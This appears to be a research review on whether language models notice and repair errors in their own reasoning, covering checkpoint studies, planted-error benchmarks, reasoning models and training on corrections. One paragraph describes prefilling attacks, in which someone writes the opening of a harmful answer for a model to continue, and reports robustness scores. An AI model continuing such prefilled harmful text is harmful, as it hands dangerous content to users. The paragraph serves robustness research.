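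A similar order appears in experiments on factual knowledge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could give the answer themselves. This task differs from revising a chain of reasoning, and the models had already finished their original training. Still, the result makes it more plausible that models learn to recognise errors and to repair them at different times.

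An acknowledgement can also lead to the right answer for a bad reason. In one GSM8K problem, someone mixes two drinks after spilling a litre of the one that is two-thirds water. The model had subtracted a full litre of water and got 14.67. After "Wait," it wrote that 14.67 was not a whole number and proposed rounding up to 15. The correct answer is 15 because the spilled litre contained only two-thirds of a litre of water, but the model did not identify its mistake in the subtraction.

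### How much of the gap comes from the test

Some of the gap between reflecting and correcting arises because Essential AI kept only questions that all checkpoints of a given size had failed. Suppose the first checkpoint fails 80 questions out of 100 and the last fails 20. The test then keeps at most 20 questions and excludes the 60 or more on which the model improved. The repair rate can rise only on questions that even the best checkpoint got wrong unaided. This doesn't limit the rate of explicit reflection in the same way, because a model can write that something is wrong without solving the problem.

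The remaining questions are also likely to involve the kinds of error that are hardest to correct. In Li's experiment, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of those made by DeepSeek, the stronger model. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up the problem incorrectly, and that these are harder to fix when the model reviews its answer.

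A few of the questions may be impossible to get right, however long pretraining runs, because the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. GSM8K-Platinum has 8% fewer questions than GSM8K, but 26% fewer that the 32-billion checkpoints always failed (50 instead of 68), so faulty questions were probably over-represented among those 68.

The small sets make the scores quite noisy. With 41 TriviaQA items, one repair moves the score by 2.4 points. If the true repair rate rose from 3% to 8% over training, the expected number of repairs would rise from about one to about three, but chance alone would typically shift each count by one or two. Essential AI averaged three runs, which removes only part of this noise. With 40 independent checkpoints, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.31 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The correlations for GSM8K and TriviaQA are below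 that, and the actual threshold is higher because checkpoints from the same run aren't independent.

The correlations also appear to combine all three model sizes, although each size had its own set of questions. The 32-billion-parameter checkpoints were tested on questions that a much stronger model had answered incorrectly. This probably lowers the correlation for repairs, because the models with the most compute had the hardest questions.

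These problems suggest that the repair rate may have improved more than the table shows. But the rise in explicit reflection could overstate how much better the models became at detecting errors. As in Li's experiment, every solution was wrong, so the scores didn't measure false alarms. "Wait," usually comes before an objection in human writing, and the models may partly have learned to object after that word. Switching answers could also never lose a correct answer, and on the seven of 27 BBH task types that offer only two options, a model that switched would always be right.

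Kou and colleagues did test for false alarms. They wrote out the correct opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error, then let the model continue both versions without a trigger. The finished base model of OLMo-3 7B, a newer open model, wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. To summarise such results, they use a standard measure from psychology:

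d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Here d′ is 0.77, and it would be 0 if the model wrote "wait" equally often in both cases. The model can therefore partly tell faulty steps from sound ones, but its results on the faulty openings alone would overstate this ability.

Their results also raise a concern about using a language model to identify reflection. They compared two AI judges with human experts on 60 sentences from the base model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning. According to the experts, the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% after the further training. One judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other's were close to the experts'. Essential AI's classifier did well against human labels, but those scores are for whole benchmarks and don't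 show whether it worked equally well on early and late checkpoints.

### Ordinary skill rises too

Almost everything a model can do improves during pretraining, so a correlation with compute is not very specific evidence. *How2Everything* (2026) tested some of the same OLMo-2 checkpoints on how-to procedures from the web, a task that involves no correction. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.09 to 10.43 over the main stage of pretraining, and its correlation with log compute across the eight checkpoints is 0.99. Results from a single model size fit a line more closely than results from three sizes together, but the comparison still shows how easily an ability can track compute.

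Essential AI's correlations therefore can't show that the models improved at self-correction in particular. A more useful test would compare each checkpoint's score with its score on the same questions without planted errors. If planted errors made an early checkpoint lose half of its correct answers and a late one only a tenth, the late one would be better at resisting errors. If both lost half, the rise in accuracy would be ordinary progress in mathematics.

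The same doubt applies to the other evidence about scale. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain from checking their own answers and using those checks to choose among them. With some checking methods, a relative version of this gain grew steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, while the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, gained nothing. However, choosing between finished answers is easier than repairing one, and a model that can solve more problems can also check more of them.

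### Compute and loss as predictors

All of these trends relate self-correction to training compute rather than to loss. Essential AI estimated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Within a single run, checkpoints with more compute nearly always have lower loss, but models of different sizes can have different losses at the same compute. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model after 2.7 trillion tokens, the 13-billion model after 1.5 trillion and the 32-billion model after 0.6 trillion had all used about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, but their losses may have differed.

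Loss is probably a better predictor than compute. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of ten sizes on a series of fixed compute budgets. At each budget, the split between model size and amount of data that gave the lowest loss on held-out games was also close to the best for solving puzzles. Models with equal compute could therefore differ in skill, and loss largely reflected the difference. Qin and colleagues likewise found that the scores of models of several sizes fell on one curve when plotted against loss.

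*EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for 20 or 40 billion tokens in total with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on general tasks and mathematics. The shorter runs had completed their learning-rate schedules, which also tends to lower the loss, while the longer run was still partway through its schedule. Some of Essential AI's early checkpoints may therefore look weaker than a model trained to completion with the same compute.

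Lower loss does not always mean better performance. Han and colleagues compared groups of models with equal compute, and the model with the lowest loss in a group was often not the best after fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues found an exception more relevant to self-correction because it concerns checking. While their models learned invented facts, the training loss could fall smoothly even as a gap between the models' ability to judge answers and their ability to produce them opened and then closed. After further training on unrelated facts, the loss on the original sentences rose and the models could no longer produce the answers, though they could still judge them fairly well. Davidson and colleagues concluded that, in that setting, loss was a reasonable guide to what a model could produce but a poor guide to what it could verify.

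*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) plotted performance against held-out loss for an ability much simpler than self-correction. It trained small models of several sizes to predict number sequences, some of which had appeared earlier in the same input. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume an earlier sequence, but one part of this ability appeared in all the models at a loss of about 0.065, and another at just over 0.1.

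Nobody appears to have published a plot of self-correction repair rates against validation loss. A first version would not be hard to make. The OLMo-2 checkpoints are public and share a tokenizer, so one could measure the loss of all 40 on the same held-out text and redraw Essential AI's charts with loss on one axis.

### Newer checkpoints

No study seems to have measured repair rates across the checkpoints of a newer open model, either. Kou and colleagues come closest by counting how often OLMo-3 7B writes "wait" at each stage of its training. The rate was 0.04 per thousand tokens at the end of main pretraining and 4.03 after mid-training, about a hundred times as high. OLMo-3's developers had added worked reasoning to the mid-training text. Kou and colleagues think the increase came from this addition, although they can't trace it to particular documents.

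They didn't report the loss, so it isn't clear how much the model's general prediction improved at the same time. Still, a hundredfold change over a short stage looks more like an effect of the text's content than of a gradual fall in loss. But the change shows only how often the model uses a word. Essential AI's checkpoints all came from before OLMo-2's mid-training, so its results don't cover this stage.

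Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, give a different reason to doubt that a smooth loss curve means smooth progress. They tested OLMo-3 checkpoints on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt contained a series of sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and ordinary benchmark scores were stable throughout.

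Resisting a misleading pattern is somewhat like recovering from planted errors in reasoning, so repair rates may fluctuate in the same way. Most of Essential AI's 32-billion-parameter checkpoints were 500 to 800 billion tokens apart, too far to detect such swings, but it did omit one checkpoint from a chart as an outlier.

Wen and colleagues also chose two checkpoints, one that did well on their tests after 4.5 trillion tokens and one that did badly after 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same post-training. They then tried prefilling attacks, in which someone writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. To resist, the model has to abandon the answer partway through. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%. This is one hand-picked pair, but it shows that more pretraining doesn't always make a model better at abandoning an answer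 it has begun.

Other abilities that self-correction might draw on seem to develop on their own schedules. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested whether a model can locate a disturbance in its own internal activity. Olmo3.1-32B answered at about chance for most of pretraining and improved only in the last few checkpoints.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested Pythia, an older family of open models, on a simple memory task. The prompt paired six names with six tasks and then asked for one of the tasks. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly, a separate classifier that read its internal state could identify the right task in 23% of cases early in training and 83% by the end, compared with 17% for a random guess. Pushing the model's internal state towards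 the classifier's prediction corrected 1.9% of the wrong answers early in training and 66.8% at the end.

The classifier, which had been trained on the right answers, decided when and how to intervene, so this result doesn't show a growing ability in the model to correct itself. It does suggest that late in pretraining a model often holds the information it would need for a correction and still gives the wrong answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related weakness in finished models, a blind spot for their own errors that averages 64.5%.

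### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use checkpoints from several open models of different sizes, including some from mid-training and some groups saved close together to catch sudden swings. It would measure every checkpoint's loss on the same recent text, in bits per byte. Ideally, it would also include pairs of checkpoints with equal compute but different loss, and pairs with equal loss but different training.

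Each checkpoint would continue from the same planted errors and from correct versions of the same solutions, which would give false alarms and damage rates as well as repairs. For its own errors, it would get questions of similar difficulty for that checkpoint, in place of the leftovers that every checkpoint had failed. It would also attempt each failed question again from scratch, with the same amount of space to write. One could then calculate:

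gain from revising = repair rate − success rate of fresh attempts

If a checkpoint corrects 14% of its errors but solves 10% of the same questions on a fresh attempt, seeing its earlier work raised its accuracy on those questions by four percentage points. A correction rate of 8% would mean that seeing the earlier work lowered its accuracy.

The test must be worded carefully because early checkpoints are bad at following instructions. *No Second Run* (2026) found that the same benchmark can give very different scores during pretraining depending on how the question is asked, and recommends taking the best score across several formats. A correction should also count only if the first answer was readable, since Chen and colleagues showed that a change of format can be mistaken for a correction. Learning to present an answer probably explains at least part of the jump that Kou and colleagues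 recorded for OLMo-3 7B on a standard maths test, from 0.1% just before mid-training to 35.7% just after it.

If the gain from revising rose as loss fell, and models of different sizes lay on the same curve, loss would track self-correction itself. If repair rates rose but the gain stayed flat, loss would track only the ability to solve problems. If self-correction jumped at mid-training while loss on ordinary text changed little, that would mean self-correction depends more on which text a model learns from than on how well it predicts text in general.

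## Is failure to self-correct a missing ability or an unused one?

A model that doesn't correct its own mistake may lack the ability to do so, or may have the ability and not use it. Loss could track an ability that the finished model rarely uses, in which case behavioural tests would not show the connection. But if the ability is missing, failure on those tests is direct evidence against the idea that lower loss brings self-correction.

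The answer seems to differ between fixing mistakes and noticing them. Models can often fix an error that someone has planted in their work once a cue prompts them to recheck it. They are much worse at noticing their own errors, and there is stronger evidence that this ability is missing.

### The 2023 result and what has changed

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a model three times, first to answer a question, then to review its answer and write feedback, and finally to answer again with the feedback in view. One of their tests, CommonSenseQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

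| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. When they used the answer key to keep GPT-3.5 from revising correct answers, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 84.3%, which means it corrected about 35% of its errors. That doesn't show it understood those errors, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

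The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Llama 2 was asked to verify its answer rather than to report any serious problems, it scored 58.0% after one round instead of 43.5%. Some of the fall therefore came from the model treating the prompt as a hint that its answer was wrong.

Newer models are better at self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports gains for most combinations of five recent models and seven tests. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. It corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones.

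On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the same model replaced 77% of its right answers with wrong ones. Its score still rose by 2.5 points, because only 11% of its answers were right initially. This looks more like guessing again than self-correction.

None of these results compares revision with using the same amount of compute for fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for a related method, in which copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, and a majority vote among independent attempts scored 88.2%.

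Revision still often hurts open models. Zhang found that it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The 2023 result still holds in many cases, though no longer as a general rule.

### The same error in two places

Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, designed *Self-Correction Bench* (first released in 2025) to separate the two explanations. Each item contains a question and a faulty answer. In one condition the faulty answer is in the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, the same text appears as the model's own output, and the model continues from there. A model that gets the right answer in the first condition evidently has the knowledge it needs, so failing in the second suggests that it isn't using it. The measure is:

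blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own output ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the user had made the error and 1.9% of the time when the same error appeared in its own output. Its blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy, 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot over 14 models and three sets of problems was 64.5%. The table covers the hardest set, 448 maths problems with errors from real model-written solutions. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own output.

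| Model | Error in user's message | Error in own output | Blind spot | Own output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 31% | 46.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0% | 45.5% | 36% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% | 77.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.0% | 26.3% | 55% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% | 69.6% |
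| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.9% | 19.4% | 75% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% | 44.2% |
| Phi-4 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 87% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 65.8% | 5.8% | 91% | 32.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% | 27.0% |

A small blind spot doesn't necessarily mean that a model corrects errors well. Llama 3.3 70B has the smallest blind spot in the table partly because it did poorly at correcting errors even when they were the user's.

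Across all three sets, "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. A single common word can't teach a model arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to solve many of these problems. Lack of arithmetic also can't explain why Qwen3 32B corrected only 0.4% of the errors in its own output on the easiest set, which contains errors such as 1 + 1 = 3. A model that has just stated its answer tends to end its turn, and "Wait" forces it to go on.

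Tsui also changed the models' internal states without changing the text, by computing the average difference between a model's states in the two conditions and subtracting it while the model processed an error in its own output. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect.

This is strong evidence that the models had an unused ability to reach the right answer, but weaker evidence that they had an unused ability to detect errors, because a model gets full credit for solving the problem from scratch, as in Essential AI's tests. Solving from scratch probably doesn't explain the whole result, since replies to users' errors on GSM8K contained almost three times as many words like "wait" and "however". But every item contained an error, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" leads a model to see an error where there is none.

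### Recovering partway through a solution

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors earlier in the solution and added no cue. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B inserted an error, and the original model continued as if it had written everything itself. In another condition, all the models continued from the same faulty openings, which a different model had written. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

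| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in a shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, yet Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 recovered from about four errors in ten. In one problem, the planted text gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay. Llama calculated the wage at that rate, then noted that the rate in the question was 1.2 and redid the calculation. Silver and colleagues take these recoveries as a sign that reasoning training amplifies something already present.

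In the same results, these two models missed more than half of the errors, and the smaller models missed about nine in ten. The errors were fairly easy to catch. Many contradicted the question, so a model could find them by rereading it.

QwQ provides better evidence of an unused ability. It recovered from 66.4% of errors in openings it had written, but only 24.0% in openings by another model. Silver and colleagues noticed that it often didn't start its usual self-checking when the opening was in an unfamiliar style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) likewise found that a change of style can impair recovery even without an error. Arithmetic doesn't become harder in another style, so QwQ probably scored lower because it didn't start checking.

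### The models' own errors

Recovery from planted errors may be a poor guide to how well a model corrects the mistakes it makes naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models got only 4.3% to 10.8% right. This is a lower bound on the unused ability, because a model might be able to fix an error and still miss it both in its own output and in a user's message. But it is far below the recovery rates for planted errors, which suggests that most natural errors are hard for the model wherever they appear.

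*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap in training. Models learned to reliably fix planted errors but didn't learn to fix their own.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5 3B, the classifier gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking solutions by the model's stated confidence gave 67%. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The classifier was less accurate for the other four models tested on new problems, at 72% to 85%.

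So the model contains information about its errors that its stated confidence hardly reflects, but it may not be able to act on that information. When Yuan and colleagues used the answer key to request revisions only of wrong solutions, accuracy rose from 60% to 61% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 71% for a 7-billion one. The smaller model fixed only about one in 40 of its wrong solutions by revising them. Yet it could often solve a problem it had failed by starting over. When it made three separate attempts at each problem, at least one was right 73% of the time.

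Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, found more capacity for repair. The study tested four open models, using only problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others. After each step, the model stated how confident it was that its solution was still on track. At the first wrong step, average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing wrong steps from sound ones.

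Theron then replaced the confidence figure at the wrong step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Solutions with the 10% figure ended in the right answer more often than those with the 95% figure, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model and the instructions. The models had been able to repair some of these errors but had failed to detect them. However, inserting the 10% figure after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

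Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B, so their results probably differ because of the tests. Theron chose problems the model could solve and placed the doubt exactly where the solution went wrong. Yuan and colleagues asked the model to revise finished solutions, including some to problems it may never solve.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) has the closest connection to loss. It examines requests that contain a false claim, which models often carry out without correcting the claim. The model's perplexity on the words of the claim was about the same whether or not it went on to correct them. This is what we would expect if the model had the ability to correct the claim but didn't always use it. However, text can have high perplexity for reasons other than being false, so the measurement doesn't prove that the model recognised the error.

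### Do more accurate models correct less?

Li found that the most accurate of three models fixed the smallest share of its errors, and called this the accuracy–correction paradox. We would expect the opposite if lower loss improved self-correction. DeepSeek solved 94.0% of the problems and fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 66.4% and fixed 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and fixed 29.1%. DeepSeek's error detection rate was 57%, between those of the other two models.

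DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five. The 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. If all three models had the same true rate, a gap this large would appear about a fifth of the time.

Within three rounds of revision, GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its errors, Claude 60.8% and DeepSeek 20.0%. Three independent tries at their single-round rates would have fixed about 61%, 64% and 42%. GPT-3.5 and Claude therefore did roughly as well as independent tries would, while DeepSeek seems to have kept making the same mistakes.

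Li's explanation, that stronger models are left with deeper errors, is plausible, but these data can't confirm it. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Claude's and 22% of DeepSeek's. As a rough calculation, if every model fixed 40% of its slips and 10% of its other errors, GPT-3.5 would correct 29% of its errors and DeepSeek 17%, close to their actual rates. Claude would correct 21%, well below its actual 29.1%. The models also classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's shares (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from all 30 errors but could come from as few as nine.

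A fairer test gives every model the same errors, as Silver and colleagues did with their shared openings. The paradox largely disappears in that test. R1 recovered in 87.0% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 46.4% and Command R7B in 8.8%. Apart from QwQ, the models that were better at the problems generally recovered more often. This supports the view that much of the paradox arises because the errors strong models still make are harder to fix, although a test with planted slips can't measure how strong models would handle a misread problem. Li could have tested this explanation by having the models correct one another's errors. If DeepSeek's errors are deeper, GPT-3.5 should fix even fewer of them than DeepSeek did.

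The paradox doesn't hold consistently even when models correct their own errors. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with the answer key, GPT-4 repaired a larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K (four out of nine, or 44%, against 35%) but a much smaller share on CommonSenseQA (19% against 57%). In Zhang's results on GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with an initial accuracy of about 80% repaired 48.1% of its errors, a larger share than the much less accurate Llama 3.1 8B.

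### Small models that have seen the answer

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave models more help than they would have in normal use. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions in arithmetic, logic and common sense. After each error, the model received its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint meant to help without giving the answer away. It then tried the question again with the hint.

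Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.45 points when models were told only that their answer was wrong and tried again. Much of the 2.45-point gain came from questions with few options, where ruling out one answer helps a lot. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 10.7 points from a plain retry on a yes-or-no test about sport, but 0.2 points on GSM8K.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its mistake with the answer in front of it won't manage without the answer. Many of the small models' hints were vague or illogical, which is good evidence of a deficit in those models. But writing a hint is a different task from correcting a solution. A model might see where it went wrong and still be bad at describing the mistake without revealing the answer, and the final attempt has only the hint to go on.

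A gain of 4.4 points would be a repair rate of 22% for a model that starts at 80% accuracy and about 7% for one that starts at 40%.

### Reasoning models

The blind spot nearly vanishes in reasoning models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of GSM8K errors in its own output and 88.9% of those in a user's message. Tsui also compared Qwen3 14B with thinking mode on and off. Across the three sets, it recovered from an average of 11.7% of errors in its own output with thinking off, 84.3% with thinking on, and 86.8% with thinking off and "Wait" added. So for planted errors, much of the benefit of thinking mode comes from getting the model to start checking.

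Models may correct errors without saying so. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give a correct final answer even when an injected error has corrupted their written reasoning.

The results are less uniform when the errors are the models' own. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined solutions in which a judge had found at least one failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models. On MathVista, a test of maths with pictures, both recovered at similar rates, and the thinking models scored higher because they made fewer mistakes. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the ordinary models recovered more often.

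Spontaneous changes of approach don't seem to help much either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million solutions, mostly from small models during reinforcement learning. About 6.3% contained a visible change of strategy, and those were usually less accurate than the rest. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Models probably change course more often on hard problems, which would explain part of the gap. But among a small model's attempts at the same maths problem, those with a change of strategy were still about six to eight percentage points less likely to be right.

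They then made the model reconsider every answer, and its accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. This gain probably doesn't reflect an unused ability to self-correct. The model repaired about 23% of its wrong answers and damaged about 23% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose mainly because two-thirds of its answers had been wrong. A second attempt that ignored the first could produce the same pattern. Some of the repairs may also be changes of format, which *The Calibration Floor* showed can be mistaken for correction.

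There is little evidence on the strongest recent models. Revision raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on a set of hard open-ended reasoning tasks by only 1.4 points, from 80.9%. The model corrected about 9% of its wrong answers and changed only 0.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* suggests that such a model may already correct itself while reasoning, leaving few errors for a second pass to fix. The blind-spot test could check this, but it requires writing part of the model's output, which most closed models don't let outsiders do. No published version of the test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

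### Telling the two readings apart

A cue such as "Wait" can prompt a model to recheck its work, but it can also imply that the work contains an error, and its position can reveal where. Researchers could separate these effects using a model's own right and wrong solutions to problems it sometimes solves. They would add the same neutral cue to every solution, and in other runs state that a solution is wrong or mark the faulty step. They would then compare each result with fresh attempts of equal length.

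Suppose fresh attempts solve 25% of the problems that the model first got wrong. If the neutral cue leads the model to repair 45% of its wrong solutions and damage only 3% of its right ones, it could already tell right solutions from wrong ones and only needed a prompt. If the repair rate reaches 45% only after someone marks the faulty step, the model can fix errors but not find them. If the rate stays at 25% even then, the model does no better by revising its earlier work than by starting over.

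Theron's results most closely match a model that can fix errors but not find them, because doubt helped when a step was wrong and hurt when it was sound. In Yuan and colleagues' study, revisions did worse than fresh attempts. Only tests with planted errors have given clear signs that a prompt alone can bring out the ability, and those tests lacked correct solutions for comparison.

The same experiment on base models with known losses would show whether loss tracks the hidden ability. If it does, repair rates with the cue should rise as loss falls, even if rates without the cue don't. Results for the four Qwen3 models in the blind-spot table suggest how far apart the two rates could be. All four models scored between 70% and 79% when the error was in the user's message, but only between 8% and 35% when it was in their own output. On errors in their own output, the 14-billion-parameter model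 did better than the 30- and 32-billion-parameter models.

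## What kinds of training produce self-correction?

Qwen3 14B corrected few of the errors planted in its own output with thinking mode off and most of them with it on. Both modes use the same base model, so pretraining loss can't explain the difference. It more likely comes from the text a model learns from or the behaviour that is rewarded in later training. Experiments support both explanations, but the effect of reward is easier to separate from the effect of loss than the effect of the text is.

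### Most training text has no mistakes left in it

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually delete the errors they notice before publishing an article, so the text a model trains on contains neither the error nor the correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly notes that the human-written solutions companies use for fine-tuning often leave out the steps where the writer checks the work.

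During pretraining, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote. When it answers a question, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Its training text contains few examples of how to continue after a mistake.

Self-correction matters more as answers get longer. If a model gets 2% of its steps wrong, only 36% of its 50-step solutions will be free of errors. If it could fix half of its errors as soon as it made them, 61% would end up free of errors, but its average loss would barely improve.

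### Putting corrections into the pretraining data

Ye and colleagues tested whether training on text that includes mistakes and their corrections helps models solve word problems. They used a program to generate school-style problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so the main difficulty is computing the quantities in a workable order. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before computing everything it depends on. They trained models on "medium" problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. For "hard" problems, the limits were 21 and 32.

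A model trained only on error-free solutions had some information about its mistakes. A classifier that read the model's internal state predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Ye and colleagues sent the model back to the end of the previous sentence whenever such a classifier detected a mistake, which raised accuracy on the longest medium problems only from 78% to 80%. Even a perfect detector, with up to 50 retries per solution, raised it only to 87%.

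They then changed the pretraining text. Before each step of a solution, their program inserted, with a fixed probability, the start of a wrong step followed by a marker meaning "go back". All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on corrections saw fewer problems.

The table also includes fine-tuning results from the fuller version of the study, *Physics of Language Models* (2024). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. All the fine-tuning runs shown used text with an error probability of 0.2.

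| Training | Longest medium problems | Longest hard problems | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free text | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| Corrections, error probability 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Corrections, error probability 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Error-free text, then the weakest LoRA run | 63.3% | 71.9% | 85.2% |
| Error-free text, then the best LoRA run | 79.0% | 86.8% | 92.9% |
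| Error-free text, then full fine-tuning | 88.3% | 95.6% | 96.9% |

Training on mistakes did not make the models error-prone. After training with an error probability of 0.2, a model went back to correct a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. These corrections could still explain a gain of 14 points if most of them rescued a solution that would otherwise have failed. Some of the gain may instead come from the model learning to avoid wrong steps after seeing them marked as wrong. Final accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better correction and how much from making fewer mistakes.

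LoRA fine-tuning on corrections barely helped, even with about as many training steps as pretraining. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining, so it amounted to a second round of pretraining. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model has to revise its internal computations after a mistake, and that this takes larger changes than LoRA can make. They advise developers to put corrections into the pretraining data and strongly discourage leaving them to fine-tuning.

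That advice may be too strong for ordinary language models. The models in this experiment had never seen a correction before fine-tuning, whereas a web corpus contains at least a few. The problems also allowed essentially one kind of mistake, and a special marker always signaled the correction.

Real mathematics with errors and corrections is hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tried making errors from correct solutions. They took the name of a quantity from later in a solution, inserted it too early and followed it with the "go back" marker. Inserting these errors with a probability of 0.1 raised average accuracy to 95.5%, nearly as high as the best results with real errors. With a probability of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.6%.

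### How a reward for right answers can encourage correction

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of corrections in its training text, because the model produces its own. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes 16 solutions to each question and a program checks the final answers. Each solution then gets a score relative to the others:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

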